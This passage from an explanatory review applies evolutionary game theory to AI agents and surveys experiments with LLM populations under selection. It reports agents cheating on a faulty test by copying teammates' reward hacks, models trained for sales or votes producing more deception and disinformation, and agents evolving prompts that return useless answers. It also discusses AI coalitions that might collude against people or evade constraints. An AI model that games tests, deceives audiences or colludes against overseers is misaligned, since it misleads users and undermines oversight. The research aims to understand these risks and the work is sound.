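Economists study such commitments with models of preference evolution, in which agents act on what they want but selection acts on what they earn, and the two can differ. Two agents that want to help fellow helpers, and can see that wish in each other, can each earn 2 in a single donation game where two purely selfish agents earn nothing. This is a counterexample to what Hendrycks calls "fitness convergence", the prediction that AIs able to edit their own values would end up valuing only their own fitness because any other value would be a handicap.

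What survives depends on how much agents can see of each other's preferences. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise earlier work by Dekel and colleagues on agents who meet at random. Only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest joint payoff, survive if everyone can see everyone else's preferences, while self-interested behaviour survives if nobody can.

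Mutants can invade an inefficient population by using a "secret handshake". They act like residents when they meet residents, but recognise each other and cooperate. Recognition can also protect a population. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies for the Moran process in a repeated social dilemma. Some strategies developed handshakes without anyone designing them, and those that best resisted invasion relied on them.

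If agents are rewarded for values that others can see, they can gain by faking those values. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model the ability to deceive as evolving alongside preferences. Agents can become more sophisticated at a cost, which gives them some chance of fooling simpler agents about their intentions. In a broad class of games, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of the extra sophistication divided by its chance of fooling the simplest agents.

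In the donation game, a lone defector among helpers gains 1. If the sophistication needed to deceive costs 0.6 and works half the time, the effective cost of deception is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so mutual help can be stable. If it costs 0.4, the effective cost is only 0.8 and mutual help is unstable. AI progress that lowered the cost of deception or raised its success rate would therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, unless detection also improved.

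Agents may also choose their partners, and Leimar and McNamara count the market effects of partner switching among the most important ideas about cooperation since Axelrod's work. In Wang and Wu's model, selfish agents can lose because they get stuck in unproductive dealings with each other. Agents who care only about the joint payoff can lose because they accept unfair shares of it. When preferences are visible, two mixtures of these motives do at least as well as any rival:

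- "morally constrained selfish" agents put the highest joint payoff first and their own share second;
- "parochial efficient" agents also seek the highest joint payoff, but care only about dealings with their own type.

When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type is sure to keep this advantage. A morally constrained agent may stay with a bad partner because the next one could be an impostor. A parochial agent gets no satisfaction from outsiders, so it loses nothing by leaving them to look for its own kind.

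This supports Hendrycks's worry that AIs might cooperate without humans, but only to a limited extent, because the model contains a single population whose members all play the same game. It has no equivalent of a human buyer or developer who decides which types multiply.

### Selfish learning and the cost of thinking

Selection can also act on the way agents learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two learning rules. Selfish learners adopted any change of strategy that raised their own payoff. The others tried to raise the joint payoff when the two players were doing about equally well, and to reduce inequality when they were not.

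In a repeated donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other in only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs. When just one learner in the pair used the fairness-and-efficiency rule, most runs ended in cooperation. That learner began by helping occasionally, then learned to make its help conditional, until helping became its selfish partner's best reply.

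Which learning rule won depended on when selection acted. If it acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. If it acted after about 60, learners that valued both fairness and efficiency drove the selfish ones to extinction, even from a small initial share. Both values were necessary, because learners that valued only efficiency tended to help partners who defected, and those that valued only fairness settled for equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning could still prevail in a few games, where selfish pairs tended to reach efficient outcomes on their own. If these results carry over to AI agents, a developer who compares agents after only a short trial will tend to pick the selfish ones.

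Calculation also uses resources. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) consider agents who maximise their own payoff plus α times the other player's, so a positive α means altruism and a negative one spite. In their main example, each player chooses a level of activity a and earns a(κa′ + m − a), where a′ is the other player's level, m is a positive constant, and κ is positive if activity helps the other player and negative if it harms them. Earlier work had shown that if all agents maximise in this way and can see each other's α, the ESS is α = κ/(2 − κ). At κ = 0.5, agents value the other's payoff a third as much as their own. At κ = −0.5, they are mildly spiteful, with α = −0.2.

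Neither altruism nor spite remains an ESS once agents can also commit to a fixed action and ignore the other player's preferences. If working out a best response lowers an agent's payoff at all, the only ESS is to play, without calculation, the action that two selfish maximisers would choose. But agents face many different games, and learning a separate action for each also lowers their payoff. In simulations with two games, when this loss was large enough, the population settled on general altruism or spite instead of a separate action for each game. When activity was harmful in 90 per cent of the games, the population ended up spiteful, with a total payoff close to the lowest in the experiment.

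### Agents that read each other's code

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players see each other's strategies before they act. This could be literally true for software, and it would change even a donation game played only once. Consider a program that reads its opponent's code, helps if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Against itself it earns 2. Any other program earns at most 0 against it, so the code-reader is an ESS even without repetition or reputation. It can also invade a population of defectors, because it earns 0 against them, as they do against each other, and 2 against its own copies.

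If reading code reduces a program's payoff even slightly, a lone code-reader can't invade a population of defectors. DiGiovanni and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for complexity block the secret handshake. Exact matching is also fragile, since two versions that differ by a single comment would defect against each other. A more tolerant program would have to predict what unfamiliar code will do, which is difficult when the "code" is a neural network. It would also need proof that the code it is shown is the code that is running. García and Traulsen think the algorithms of commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent. People have no code to show, so this kind of cooperation could exclude them too.

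### Changing the payoffs

People can try to change which strategies survive by changing what those strategies earn. In the rule-breaking example, either a fine above 200 or a detection rate above 10 per cent would make the 5 per cent opportunity unprofitable. The penalty has to affect whatever people copy. A fine on one user does little to slow the spread of a model if other users keep buying it. Withdrawing the whole model after a single detected offence would be a much stronger deterrent, because when a hundred copies each take an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one detection is 99.4 per cent.

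Penalties like these restrain opportunists without removing them from the population. Hendrycks takes this point from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Boehm observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, but people who restrain themselves to avoid punishment still pass on their inclination to aggression. Training objectives have the same limit because they reward the behaviour that testers observe. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software changed how the engine ran during a test.

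Hendrycks therefore proposes safeguards inside the AI as well. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions before the agent takes them, and another is automated inspection of neural networks. If these safeguards worked, they could also make an agent's commitments visible to buyers, who could then reward honest agents directly. They could still miss an AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe.

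For conflicts between many AIs, Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs, set up with human help, that would band together against any member trying to dominate. The idea is based on how human groups resist would-be tyrants. Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against people. Keeping the members dependent on humans would require artificial constraints, and selection might eventually favour AIs that evade them.

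The members of a Leviathan would also have to spend resources on policing, and a member that left this to the others would save its own resources. García and Traulsen describe a model in which players can contribute to a common pool, contribute and also punish those who don't, contribute nothing, or stay out for a small guaranteed income. If everyone has to take part, defectors prevail. If players can stay out, punishers are the most common type in the long run, but the population still cycles between cooperation and defection. An AI coalition with similar incentives could break down from time to time, and even one breakdown might be disastrous for people.

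Hendrycks also calls for companies and countries to cooperate to reduce competition, and for regulation like that of aviation, but introduced before accidents rather than after them. If rules bind only some developers, the others can still gain fully from the behaviour the rules prohibit. Selection then favours the unregulated systems, unless they can be identified and kept out of regulated markets.

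## What has happened when AI agents were put under selection?

Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of this theory by making language models compete in simulated populations. Many of the experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that later studies have reused. A model describes a complete strategy in words, because models asked for one move at a time can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying their last move. A model then translates the description into a program. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. An aggressive agent draws one of the 25 aggressive programs at random for every match, and agents with the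 three attitudes compete in a Moran process until only one attitude is left. With ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive agents usually took over less often than expected by chance.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using populations of 12 agents and 500 runs per condition. The prompt had three versions: "Default" described the game openly, "Prose" disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and "Refine" had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. When each attitude started with four agents, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality was in the other two. Aggression never won more than 27 per cent of runs, which is below the 33 per cent expected if payoffs made no difference.

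Aggression did much better, winning between 52 and 77 per cent of runs, when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite. But a group of eight out of 12 would take over in 67 per cent of runs by chance, and aggression beat that in only three of the 12 combinations. Random errors also helped aggression when the attitudes started out equal, probably because cooperators that retaliate against deliberate defections also retaliate against accidental ones. The Refine prompt made aggressive programs more effective too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised aggression's share of wins from 2 to 23 per cent in error-free runs with equal starting numbers.

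The count of cooperative wins depended on which model translated the strategies into code. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar tested four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all their strategies. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 6 of 12 combinations, but this rose to 9 when a different model re-translated about a tenth of the strategies. Cooperative and neutral agents were often almost tied, so small changes decided which came first. Aggression never came first with either translator.

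### Applying the ESS test

Zúñiga Bolívar's study of the four Western models includes the average payoffs between attitudes, so the ESS test can be applied to them directly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt, the payoffs per round were:

| Payoff to | against aggressive | against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| Cooperative | 0.985 | 2.574 |

A lone cooperator among aggressors earns 0.985 while they earn 1.290, and a lone aggressor among cooperators earns 1.796 while they earn 2.574. Neither can invade, so each attitude is an ESS against the other. If cooperators make up a share x of a large population, they earn 0.985(1 − x) + 2.574x and aggressors earn 1.290(1 − x) + 1.796x. The two are equal at x = 0.28, so selection favours cooperators only when they exceed about 28 per cent of the population.

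Most of the other combinations favour cooperation more clearly. Cooperators resist aggressors in all 12, and in nine they can also invade a population of aggressors. This would be impossible in a single round of the dilemma, but here the "cooperative" programs are mostly conditional and some "aggressive" ones respond to cooperation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, aggressors almost never cooperated with each other, but when they met cooperators, about 30 per cent of both sides' moves were cooperative. The three combinations in which aggressors resist cooperators are the same three in which aggression won more than 67 per cent of the runs with errors and an aggressive majority, even though the payoffs used here come from error-free matches.

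The test leaves out the neutral agents, whose own payoffs the study does not list, so it can't show whether they would invade either population. It also leaves out luck, which matters a great deal among 12 agents. If fitness equals payoff, the Moran formula gives a single cooperator among 11 of these Gemini aggressors a 6 per cent chance of taking over, and a single aggressor among 11 cooperators a 3 per cent chance. A mutant with the same fitness as the other agents would have an 8 per cent chance.

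### An early experiment with generosity

Starting conditions also seemed to matter in one of the first experiments of this kind, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes. Twelve agents played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved earlier. The richer half survived each generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

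Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed cooperation in three of the five runs. First-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 per cent of the donor's resources in those runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. They suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to locate it. GPT-4o agents ended up poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed.

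It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make the strategies it reads more generous, or less, generosity can rise or fall even when survival is random.

### Group size and population size

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant was told to be either "collective" or "selfish". Users compared their payoffs with those of a random peer, and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, contributions double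 in value and the group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that can run out.

The table shows the average state of the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
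|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. A player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Group size also changes who benefits from cooperation. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of collective users, who then earn more than most other people and attract imitators. A group of 64 with no selfish member almost never forms. Retaliation is also harder in large groups, because players see only how many others cooperated and can't single out a defector.

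A larger *population* can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six whose members each start with 40 units and can pay up to 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. Huynh and colleagues gave the agents no attitudes. They treated five commercial models as the competing strategies and took the payoffs from games in which the models played one another.

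When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than the others, even if the group fails. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the models favoured by selection reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30, split at random into groups of six, an agent that ruins its own group also falls behind agents in successful groups. At a 50 or 90 per cent risk, selection in this larger population favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share. At 10 per cent, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in both populations. The results also depended on how strong selection was and on which models took part.

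### Agents that see each other's programs

Programs that read each other's code could in theory sustain cooperation even in a single game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's code as input. They told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving anyone, others to deceive where it helped, and a third set only to maximise their payoff. After each match, the agents could study the opponent's program and rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

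In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their opponent, the simple payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix was. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write as programs.

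The result is weaker evidence about code-reading than the design might suggest, because programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of ten matches and then relied mainly on how the opponent had played. The "deceptive" agents also did little better than their opponents, so the deceptive population may have been stable without deception succeeding.

### Selection without strategy

When models rewrite strategies between generations, as they did in Vallinder and Hughes's study, the effects of selection are hard to separate from those of the rewriting. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Agents earned 100 units per answer. Those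 that went bankrupt were replaced by new agents, whose prompts were rewritten from those of profitable agents. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so none could plan around the rule.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another market had no fines but charged for every token (roughly a piece of a word) agents wrote. Average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and models make more mistakes when they don't write out their working.

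In the control runs, where chance alone decided which agents disappeared and which were copied, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this increase was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the increase in the market with fines. Without the control, an experimenter might have credited all of the improvement in that market to selection. In the token market, selection pushed accuracy down even though rewriting seemed to push it up.

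This is good evidence that selection can produce a harmful trait that nobody rewarded directly. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to Hendrycks's selfish behaviour, because the survivors kept costs low while giving customers useless answers. The experiment does not test evolutionary stability in any interesting sense, because the agents never interacted and their earnings did not depend on what other agents did. The collapse also required customers who paid for answers without checking them.

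### Training and imitation

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Success and dishonesty rose together:

- a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing;
- a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric;
- a 7.5 per cent increase in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour.

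This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The experiment concerns training, in which feedback changes a model, rather than the spread of one variant through a population, so it bears on selection indirectly. If buyers copied whichever model sold most or won most votes, the more dishonest versions would have had the advantage in these simulations.

Behaviour can also spread without any such advantage. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. In teams using GPT-5.6 Luna, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where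 it saw an accepted cheat.

This partly resembles payoff-biased imitation, because "accepted" signals success. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents also copied cheats that had failed. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code can act as both permission and a worked example of how to pass the test.

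In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and labelled nothing as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over better within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Cheating spread easily but was poorly retained, and selection cannot build on behaviour that is not retained. Storing accepted cheats in a shared memory or training on them might improve retention, but Vaid did not test either.

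### Limits of the experiments

In most of these populations, a "selfish" agent is one instructed to be selfish. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that such instructions can have the opposite effect. They ran 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with five commercial models, stating the payoffs as penalties. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At higher stakes, this pattern reversed for Claude and Gemini. A population that ends up 90 per cent "selfish" may therefore behave differently in a game with different payoffs.

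Using models without assigned attitudes only partly solves the problem, because a model's apparent strategy can still be partly an effect of the prompt. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested paid into the pool even when there was no risk of catastrophe, but most of them paid much less once told in the prompt that only their own final cash mattered.

The payoffs raise a similar difficulty. Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff in a game by ten changed how often models cooperated, even though this leaves the game's stable strategies unchanged and only speeds up the replicator dynamics. A payoff table measured at one scale may therefore not hold at another. Experimenters also decided what counted as success. The two markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues produced opposite results from the same starting prompt, and none of these studies measured what real buyers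 or developers reward.

In these studies, selection also acted only on prompts, programs or the choice between finished models, not on successive generations of trained weights. Usually only two to six types competed. In the Moran experiments, no new strategies appeared during a run, so a winning attitude had beaten only the two others.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested language models against a wider range of opponents. The models chose each move themselves and competed against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, in populations of 24 whose members reproduced according to their scores. The language models nearly always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating and did disastrously in hostile populations. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals,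 including OpenAI's model. Each of the four main tournaments was run only once, so luck may have decided some of the results.
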